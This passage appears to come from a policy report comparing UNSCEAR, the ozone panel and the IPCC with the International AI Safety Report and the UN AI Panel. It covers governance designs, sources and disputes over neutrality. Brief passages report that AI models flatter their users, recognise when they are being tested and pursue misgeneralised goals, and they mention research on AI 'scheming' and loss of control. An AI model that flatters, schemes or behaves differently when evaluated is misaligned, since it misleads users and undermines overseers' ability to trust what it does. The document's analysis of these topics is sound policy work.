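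### Radiation: scientists whom states nominate

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, when the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom were testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes a committee of 31 states, each of which nominates its own experts. Governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but they do not approve the reports, as Pouget and colleagues point out. The nominated scientists settle the text themselves at the committee's sessions, and the General Assembly then acknowledges it in a resolution.

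This separates science from government less fully than the ozone panel does, because states choose their own experts and can pick loyal ones. The nominees also have more power than those on the Safety Report's Advisory Panel, because they share responsibility for the text. Velasco and colleagues add that experts from rich countries long dominated UNSCEAR, that most states have no seat on it, and that it can be slow to take up new issues.

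Governments supply UNSCEAR with data, a contribution that has no close equivalent in the AI assessments. UNSCEAR's secretariat has asked countries to name contact persons to coordinate the collection of national data on radiation exposure, the United Nations reported, and the committee evaluates what they send. A government that has supplied measurements has some stake in the result even if it does not approve the report's wording. National AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, could supply data for an AI assessment in the same way.

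UNSCEAR also avoids the most contentious questions. It estimates radiation doses and their effects, but it leaves safety standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and does not weigh the economic benefits of nuclear technology. A government can accept its estimate of the cancer risk from a given dose and still decide to build a reactor.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

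| Condition | Ozone panel | UNSCEAR | AI assessments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A narrow question | How much ozone is disappearing, and why | How much radiation people receive, and what it does to them | Capabilities, misuse, jobs, inequality and more |
| A small or stable field | About 300 researchers prepared the 1998 edition | Fairly stable | Large, fast-moving and partly secret |
| Limited conflict with companies | Few makers of CFCs, and substitutes they could sell | The committee leaves limits and economics to others | Few leading developers, but no obvious substitute |
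| A user waiting for the answer | A treaty with scheduled reviews | Agencies that set safety standards | No treaty, though some laws depend on expert judgement |

AI assessments do worst on the first condition. Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by splitting it into smaller events. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup pump fails independently one time in 100 (invented numbers), both happen about once in 100,000 years. This works because engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can do this for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended environments. They also find no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risk.

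AI companies have more reason than CFC makers did to dispute a finding that their product is dangerous. A chemical company could sell a replacement for CFCs, but an AI company told that its best model is too dangerous to release has nothing comparable to sell. So although a few firms build the most advanced AI systems, much as a few chemical companies made most CFCs, this similarity matters less than it first appears. The ozone treaty also has a separate panel for technology and economics, on which industry experts serve alongside academics and officials. This hasn't kept industry out of the science entirely, since NOAA lists an employee of an American air-conditioning trade institute as a co-author of a chapter in the 2026 assessment.

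No AI treaty calls for an expert assessment, but the European Union's AI Act creates nearly the same demand. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", and somebody has to judge which tools qualify. An expert body that answered this one question would resemble the ozone panel more than either AI assessment does now.

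A treaty is not enough by itself. Climate negotiators have had one since 1992 and still fight over the IPCC's summaries. Cost is the likelier difference between the ozone and climate cases. By the early 1990s, the ozone treaty's technical experts had found substitutes for CFCs in every sector. Developing countries got ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals and a fund that paid their additional costs, so their governments could accept the science without facing ruinous costs. Few governments expect limits on AI to be so cheap. A government that sees AI mainly as a strategic contest, as the United States does, will treat an AI assessment much as oil-producing countries treat IPCC reports.

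### Three designs for AI

Three proposals from 2024 and 2025 divide the work between scientists and governments in different ways. Pouget and colleagues proposed two separate reports, one slow and one fast. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from an initiative based at Oxford, proposed a council of governments that could vote on the text. Robert Trager also worked on the two-report proposal. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposed that AI's largest research conference lead the work of building consensus.

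| Design | What it keeps from the IPCC | What it drops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pouget and colleagues: slow UN report | Governments agree the scope and help shape the text | Little, though they allow for looser approval |
| Pouget and colleagues: fast expert report | Independent scientists synthesise research | Government approval, and the long cycle |
| Morse and colleagues | Governments approve the report, and can record dissent | Consensus among governments, and the authors' power to refuse wording |
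| Bommasani | Long deliberation among experts, and rules on conflicts of interest | Any formal role for governments |

### Two reports at two speeds

Pouget and colleagues thought no single process could satisfy everyone. Including more countries slows a report down, covering the topics those countries care about makes it less coherent, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest evidence. They therefore proposed two reports with different tasks. The UN would produce one in cycles of several years, covering AI's benefits as well as its risks, with officials and scientists working on the text together. Pouget and colleagues thought the relationships formed through this work would be valuable in themselves. Independent academics would produce the other at least once a year, covering the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have no say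 in the answers, so the academics could attempt forecasts that diplomats would dispute.

The UN report and the faster academic report would stay in contact without depending on each other. The UN could formally request the academic report as evidence for its own, and some experts could work on both. If the UN had to wait for the academics, or the academics had to match the UN's conclusions, each report would lose its advantage.

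Most of an IPCC cycle is spent on the outline, nominations, drafting and reviews, so government approval adds less time than people may expect. Even the ozone panel, which has a narrower subject and no approval step, needs about two years. But governments also cause delay at the start of a cycle, as the dispute over the IPCC's current timetable shows.

If this design had existed in February 2026, when the United States declined to sign the Safety Report, the fast report would still have come out, because it needed no signature. The slow report would not have been ready, but American delegates might have fought over its outline or stayed away, as they did from the IPCC's session in 2025. In either case the other governments could have carried on, but they would have been writing a shared account of AI without the country where many leading AI companies are based.

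The fast report also needed a permanent host institution. Pouget and colleagues compared the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. They rated the network "strong" at withstanding political disputes because it was small and technical, but cautioned that its members were still government bodies. That rating looks generous after the American refusal. The Science Council is less tied to geopolitical rivalries, but its funding often comes project by project.

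### A council that can outvote one government

Morse and colleagues wanted to give governments a say without giving any one of them a veto. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to a council for three years. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts, none currently tied to industry or government, would write an annual report from the work of four specialist groups. Each group could include up to three people with industry ties, because they know things that outsiders do not. The experts would be expected to include every credible position, which would make it easier to agree on a single text.

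The council would then review it. Changing any passage would require a two-thirds vote, or 27 of the 40 states, so any 14 could block a change. A state that lost the vote could add a dissenting footnote. Morse and colleagues compared these footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a country join a treaty but exempt itself from a particular clause.

In 2014, governments blocked the IPCC's income-group figures simply by withholding their agreement. Under the Oxford rule, they would have needed 27 votes, which they probably could not have won from governments as divided as those in Berlin. But the rule would let 27 governments on the council overrule the experts and insert a false statement, whereas IPCC authors can refuse wording that their evidence does not support. Approving the whole report would also take two-thirds of the council, so 14 states could hold it up.

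The council is modeled on the governing bodies of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which oversee safety standards. Voting is a reasonable way to choose a standard, because members are deciding what to do, but it makes much less sense as a way to settle how likely an AI system is to help someone build a weapon. Morse and colleagues defend the vote mainly as faster, since a yearly report leaves little time to wait for consensus.

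Under this design, the United States could have objected to specific findings in 2026 instead of only declining to sign. Morse and colleagues wanted a norm that leading AI countries sit on the council, so an American delegate could have proposed amendments and, if they failed, recorded the objection in a footnote that showed other governments which findings it disputed. But no voting rule can make a government take its seat, and an administration that considered the UN's work on AI an overreach might well have left it empty.

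### Handing the task to a research conference

Rishi Bommasani, then at Stanford, who helped write the first full Safety Report, distinguishes collecting evidence from forming a consensus about it. He considers the Safety Report the best available collection of evidence, but thinks no institution yet helps AI researchers work out what they agree on. He thinks the AI summits are too political for the task and that other conferences draw a narrower range of people than NeurIPS, an annual machine-learning conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024.

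He suggests starting with inexpensive trials. A standing group could work on contested questions all year, and NeurIPS could invite papers that try to resolve them. The conference could also hold debates and survey researchers before and after to see whether anyone had changed their mind. Its attendees are not a random sample of experts, but surveying them would still provide a count of expert opinion on the gravest risks, which both AI assessments lack.

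His sample questions are narrow, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a regulator to use and how to decide which models a law should cover. A US executive order under President Biden required developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others consider computing power a poor guide to danger, and others would use it only together with other measures. Researchers could plausibly narrow that disagreement by comparing how well each measure predicts harm.

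Bommasani expects colleagues to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's remit and that AI researchers are too divided. He answers that the conference has repeatedly widened its remit, and that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before the IPCC's long deliberations. He concedes that seeking consensus can obscure extreme possibilities, and that these are what AI experts disagree about most.

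Industry money is a harder problem. Companies help fund NeurIPS, and their employees attend and help lead it. Bommasani thinks the conference can handle this much as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, whereas almost every company at the conference has an interest in which models the law should cover.

He also uses "legitimate" in a narrower sense than governments would, to mean that the participants are scientists and that scientists can easily join. A Kenyan minister might find the result credible and still ask who had consulted Kenya. The American refusal would not have affected this design, because governments would have had nothing to sign and American researchers could still have taken part. But that also means no government would have committed itself to anything.

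### What the UN chose instead

The March 2025 draft resolution, to which Morse and colleagues were responding, proposed a 40-person advisory committee elected by the General Assembly and 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General. The final resolution has a single panel of 40 experts. As the Oxford group had suggested, the Secretary-General proposed a list of experts and governments voted on it, though the vote went to the whole General Assembly rather than a council. The UN did not adopt the proposed votes on the text, dissenting footnotes or ban on experts with industry ties.

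The UN AI Panel most closely resembles UNSCEAR and the ozone panel, since scientists control the text and governments receive it. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this design in 2024, arguing that UNSCEAR's model suits a stable science that avoids economics. They also argued that a purely scientist-led UN process might weaken the treatment of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. The panel's remit is much broader than UNSCEAR's and includes AI's economic benefits, and the panel has no treaty review to report to.

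There are now two international assessments of AI, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but both are fast and neither gives governments a role in settling the text. There is no slow report in which officials have to argue with scientists over the evidence. The two existing assessments also share a leader, Bengio, which goes well beyond the overlap of experts that Pouget and colleagues had in mind.

The dissenting footnote is probably the easiest of the rejected ideas to revive when governments review the panel's terms in 2027. It would delay a report by a few weeks at most, and the experts would keep control of the main text. Some governments might use it for propaganda. But a government that had the chance to object to a finding and said nothing would find it harder to dispute that finding later. At present, neither AI assessment puts any government in that position.

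## The dispute over whether AI assessments are neutral

No government has approved the text of either AI assessment, so a minister who dislikes a finding can say that the authors were biased. Officially, neither body recommends policies, and in that sense both are neutral, but most of their critics object instead to the sources, the choice of subject, the definitions, or Bengio himself. Some also doubt that the IPCC is neutral.

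### Preprints and company documents

Much AI research first appears as a preprint, a paper that researchers post online before peer review. An assessment that relies on preprints and company documents may repeat claims that no independent expert has checked, and the companies have a stake in the assessment's conclusions.

There appears to be no published analysis of the Safety Report's sources, so the figures below are an original count. They cover the section on loss of control in the 2026 edition, where the evidence is recent and the findings are among the most disputed. The report cites 64 sources for the first time in that section.

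| Type of source | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preprints | 26 | 41% |
| Journal articles | 15 | 23% |
| Conference and workshop papers | 12 | 19% |
| Publications by the UK government or RAND, an American research organisation | 6 | 9% |
| Other documents that AI companies published | 3 | 5% |
| Book chapters | 2 | 3% |

Five of the 64 new sources in the section have the asterisk that marks company research. Two more, from Anthropic's websites, have no asterisk, although the rule seems to cover them. The section also cites 17 sources from earlier in the edition, nine of which have an asterisk. In all, about a fifth of the 81 sources come from AI companies or mainly from their employees.

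That is a modest share, but the company sources matter most where the section describes the newest models. Judging by their titles, only two of the 15 journal articles are mainly about how AI models behave. Most of the others deal with the history, ethics or philosophy of the risk, and one is a decades-old talk by Alan Turing. Bengio and colleagues say that leading models are starting to recognise when someone is testing them, and cite documents by Anthropic and OpenAI about their own models, plus three preprints. Companies have little obvious reason to invent such a result, so it is more believable than a claim of a high test score. But readers still depend on the companies to publish all such results.

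A preprint can still be a good paper. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research that companies, academics and others cited in public comments on AI rules. All types of commenter cited preprints at similar rates, so the practice is common across the field. Of the 921 preprints they cited, 401, or 43.5%, later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more may follow because many were recent. At that rate, about 11 of the 26 preprints in the loss-of-control section would eventually pass peer review. Excluding work that has not been peer reviewed would also leave out a significant part of the field, as *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review limited to peer-reviewed papers, acknowledges.

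The IPCC gives priority to peer-reviewed work, so the share of journal articles in one of its chapters is almost certainly much higher than 23%. But after two years of peer review, a temperature record is still useful, while a test of an AI model may describe a product that nobody uses anymore.

The way the writers choose sources is harder to defend. According to Bommasani, they judge a source's quality by its originality, impact, and openness about its methods, limitations and opposing views. These criteria are sensible, but each writer has to judge how well a source meets them. In public health, by contrast, reviewers score studies with a standard system called GRADE to decide which can inform policy.

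Judging papers by impact may also favour industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers with funding from large technology companies attract more citations and are more insular in what they cite. The Safety Report's asterisk would not show most of this influence, because the mark depends on who published a paper and where its authors work. A company-funded university paper therefore has no asterisk.

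### Disagreement among AI researchers

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton now warn that AI could lead to human extinction, but LeCun has long dismissed the idea. Climate science has no comparable split over its central finding. Counts have repeatedly found that, among climate papers that take a position on the cause of the current warming, 97% or more attribute it to people.

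The best-known measure of opinion among AI researchers is a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 people. Half of them put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

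The same survey suggests that researchers do not divide neatly into two camps. When asked about machines that can outperform people at every task, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. So about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33) were optimists who saw a real danger, a position that is easy to miss in the public quarrel between Bengio and LeCun.

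The survey's organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He told Scientific American that he declined because many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the results exaggerate researchers' concern. The results are also three years old, and opinions may have moved in either direction since. Despite his objection to the survey, Dietterich later became a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report.

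Comparing these figures with the 97% is also somewhat unfair to AI researchers. The climate figure concerns the cause of warming that scientists have already measured, whereas the survey respondents were making a forecast about machines that nobody had built. Climate scientists also disagree about some forecasts, such as how likely a major ocean current is to collapse. Few AI researchers would deny that leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Bengio and colleagues report. An AI assessment can therefore claim broad agreement on some of what current systems do, but not on extinction.

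When experts disagree, an assessment can still help by explaining what they disagree about. The 2026 Safety Report does this well for AI's effect on jobs. Some economists expect modest effects, while others expect much lower wages and employment if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear, and a finance minister can watch for evidence on both.

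The section on loss of control also explains what experts disagree about, but it covers the sceptics' side less fully. It cites six sources for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible and four for the opposite view. One of the four is a survey of sceptics' arguments co-written by Roman Yampolskiy, who is known for predicting catastrophe. Another, co-written by Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the Safety Report, analyses popular arguments against the risk. None of the four is by LeCun, or by Arvind Narayanan or Sayash Kapoor, the two well-known sceptics who worked on the edition. The report also cites the 2023 survey as evidence that experts disagree, but gives none of its figures.

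Even an excellent account of a disagreement cannot do everything that a consensus does. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that delegates to the UN climate talks usually do not question the view of climate change that governments have already agreed in the IPCC. The delegates can start bargaining from that view. If governments agree only that experts disagree about a danger, one government can cite the disagreement to justify a strict law and another can cite it to justify waiting.

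### Choosing "safety" as the subject

Some critics think that a report on "safety" and "frontier" risks takes a side through its choice of topic. A government that mainly wants AI in its hospitals and schools may feel that others have chosen the topic for it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) argued that a UN panel should report on benefits as well as risks so that as many countries as possible take part, according to the summary in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

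The word "safety" can also be too narrow to cover people's worries about AI. *AI Safety for Everyone* calls for a more inclusive view of what the field covers and why people work in it. Someone who studies biased hiring software may consider bias a safety problem, but the 2026 Safety Report leaves it to other assessments.

Some of the wording supports the critics. On his website, Bengio described the report as studying the impact AI could have "if governments and wider society fail" to do more, which assumes that more is needed. The 2026 edition says that officials concerned with loss of control "must prepare" for it, even though nobody knows how likely it is or when it might happen. This doesn't recommend a particular policy, but it does tell officials to take the risk seriously. LeCun would presumably object that something so unlikely doesn't require preparation.

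The defence of focusing on risks is that every assessment needs a defined subject. A medical review of a drug's side effects can leave out the drug's benefits without being biased, as long as readers know what it covers. The 2026 International AI Safety Report states early on that it focuses on risks and that AI can also bring significant benefits. Under its governing principles, the IPCC has a similarly one-sided subject, the risk of human-induced climate change.

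This answers the charge that studying risks is inherently biased. But governments negotiate the outline of an IPCC report, whereas the Safety Report's original rules let Bengio decide its scope. A critic could accept everything in the 2026 edition and still object that one person decided what governments most needed to know about AI.

### The UN panel's definition of AI

Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that the UN AI Panel tried so hard to sound neutral that it left out the people who build AI. He traces the problem to the panel's definition of AI, which he compares with three earlier definitions.

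| Definition | How it describes AI systems | Where people appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, 2019 | They pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy | They set the goals and design the system |
| OECD, 2023 | They have "explicit or implicit objectives" and infer how to produce outputs | Nowhere |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | They have the same kinds of objectives but are again "designed to operate" with some autonomy | They design the system |
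| UN AI Panel, 2026 | They "perceive, learn and act" | Nowhere |

Salvaggio argues that this language affects how the panel explains harm. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter their users. He replies that companies strengthened this tendency by training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and that executives then released the products. A minister who reads the panel's version might ask how to make chatbots more honest, while Salvaggio would want the minister to ask why a company chose to reward flattery. He also objects that the panel writes almost nothing about the workers who label training data and treats copyright mainly as an obstacle to spreading AI.

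He contrasts this with the IPCC, which has repeatedly stated that human activity causes global warming. In his view, an AI assessment could name human causes just as plainly and remain scientifically neutral.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the IPCC attributes warming to humanity in general, and its summaries tend to avoid naming the countries or industries responsible. In 2014 governments deleted even figures that only sorted countries by income. The equivalent statement about AI would be that people make it, which nobody disputes. Salvaggio wants the panel to identify companies, executives and their business decisions. That would go further than IPCC summaries usually do, and perhaps further than governments would have allowed if the panel's text had needed their approval.

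Salvaggio also goes too far when he describes the behaviour of AI models as "engineered". Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Nobody had designed the agent to do that. But a company can be responsible for selling a product that does things its engineers never intended, so his main point does not depend on the word.

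The panel states in one bullet point that the "primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". Salvaggio calls the sentence sensible and wants the next report to start from it. The sentence is also good evidence for his criticism, because the panel evidently could describe human responsibility clearly, which makes its vagueness elsewhere harder to excuse.

Salvaggio partly blames Bengio for the UN AI Panel's wording. He thinks Bengio's concern with extinction draws attention to what AI systems can do and away from the people who shape them. The 2026 Safety Report is evidence against this explanation, because Bengio had far more control over that text and it is more careful on this point. It defines deception as behaviour that produces false beliefs in others, and a note adds that the definition assumes nothing about consciousness. The section on loss of control also discusses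 companies' economic incentives and the access and permissions that people give to AI systems. The panel's wording may have more to do with 40 people drafting a report in four months.

### A Chair who campaigns

In 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer kinds of AI. Critics can reasonably ask whether someone with such firm public views should lead both international assessments.

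Readers may struggle to separate Bengio's campaigning from his role as Chair. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) covered his presentation of the first full edition in Paris. The article opened with his personal warning about a "frantic race" between technology companies, and a caption said the Safety Report had "pushed for tighter regulations". The caption was wrong, since the first edition proposed no regulations. But a less outspoken Chair would have made the mistake less likely.

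The assessment also cites Bengio's own research, and he is the first author of four of the 64 sources counted above. One of the four is the only source for a proposal to build AI systems that make predictions but have no goals of their own, and that could help oversee less trustworthy systems. LawZero is working on the same idea. Bengio and colleagues present it as one of several promising directions, and IPCC authors cite their own papers too, since the Bureau often picks authors for having written the important ones. But the IPCC has review editors who check how authors deal with criticism, while the Safety Report's original rules gave Bengio the final say over such passages.

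Bengio does not appear to have answered the objection directly, but he has tried to keep his roles separate. In his interview with Transformer about the 2026 edition, he spoke as a researcher, not as Chair, when he argued that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest". The edition's disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the Chair's views. According to Mila, he and Maria Ressa explained that the UN AI Panel makes no policy recommendations because they wanted to keep its work strictly evidence-based and feared that recommendations would politicise it.

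These precautions help, but they only address what Bengio recommends. The objection is also about how he weighs the evidence, and changing roles halfway through an interview can do little about that.

A better defence is that almost everyone qualified for the job has an opinion. The IPCC's rules treat a strongly held view as a bias to balance within the team, not a reason to disqualify someone. By that standard, the Safety Report did fairly well, since Narayanan, Kapoor and Dietterich all worked on the 2026 edition.

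The 2026 edition includes some of the caution these critics usually ask for. Bengio and colleagues write that current AI agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" and that AI systems cannot yet escape human control. They also cite a paper that compares research on AI "scheming" with the search for language in apes, a field whose early successes persuaded few linguists. But they cite it only to support the need for more rigorous methods, so a reader would not learn that some experts think the scheming research may be making similar mistakes. The sceptics may have influenced the edition's account of present systems more than its account of the long-term danger. A signed dissent from Narayanan would be better evidence of balance than his name on the contributors' list.

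### Doubts about the IPCC's own neutrality

So far the IPCC has served as the standard, but not everyone thinks it is as neutral as it aims to be. Buck and colleagues describe it as "policy neutral in principle", but add that it has symbolic power to make some courses of action seem legitimate. They draw on social scientists who call this "de facto governance", meaning that the IPCC steers research and policy without acknowledging it. For example, many of the scenarios in a report might meet a temperature target by removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. Ministers may then start to treat carbon removal as a normal part of a climate plan, and funders may pay for more studies of it, even though the report made no recommendation.

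The criticism is not hostile, since one of the paper's four authors, Oliver Geden, is a vice-chair of the IPCC's Working Group III, and the paper is mainly about how the IPCC should handle AI tools. In one of its scenarios, groups with their own agendas use AI to write rival versions of an IPCC report from the same literature, and readers choose the version they like. Buck and colleagues think much of the IPCC's value comes from the discussions in which scientists and governments work out a shared account. AI could quickly produce a perfectly balanced summary, but governments would not have agreed to it.

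AI assessments can steer policy in the same way. In the 2026 Safety Report, each risk section on malfunctions, jobs or autonomy lists "evidence gaps" and "challenges for policymakers". A research funder looking for a topic could easily treat the evidence gaps as priorities, but subjects the edition left out, such as privacy, have no such list.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, is much more hostile. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, which the institute wrote after the Bletchley summit, warns against copying the IPCC's mistakes. It repeats critics' claims that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with people who share their ideology. The institute also feared that an AI panel might one day have the power to approve new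 models before companies could sell them. Neither AI assessment has received that power.

The IPCC's false claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035 is one famous example that supports the charge of pessimism. But governments also push for less pessimistic summaries when they approve them, as they did in Berlin in 2014.

There is better evidence for the pressure to conform. Researchers who watched IPCC authors during the sixth assessment cycle found that people with less standing were more likely to stop arguing. But the people they described were mostly junior scientists and authors from poorer countries, not climate sceptics.

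The third criticism is the weakest. The Bureau chooses the authors, so a government that wanted to pack the teams with its supporters would need the help of Bureau members from rival countries.

The IPCC can admit that its authors have values and still defend its reports, because governments with opposing interests can challenge its summaries and anyone can read the review comments. The Safety Report has neither safeguard. The charge of stacked author teams also fits it better than it fits the IPCC, because the report's original rules let a Chair with well-known views appoint every writer.
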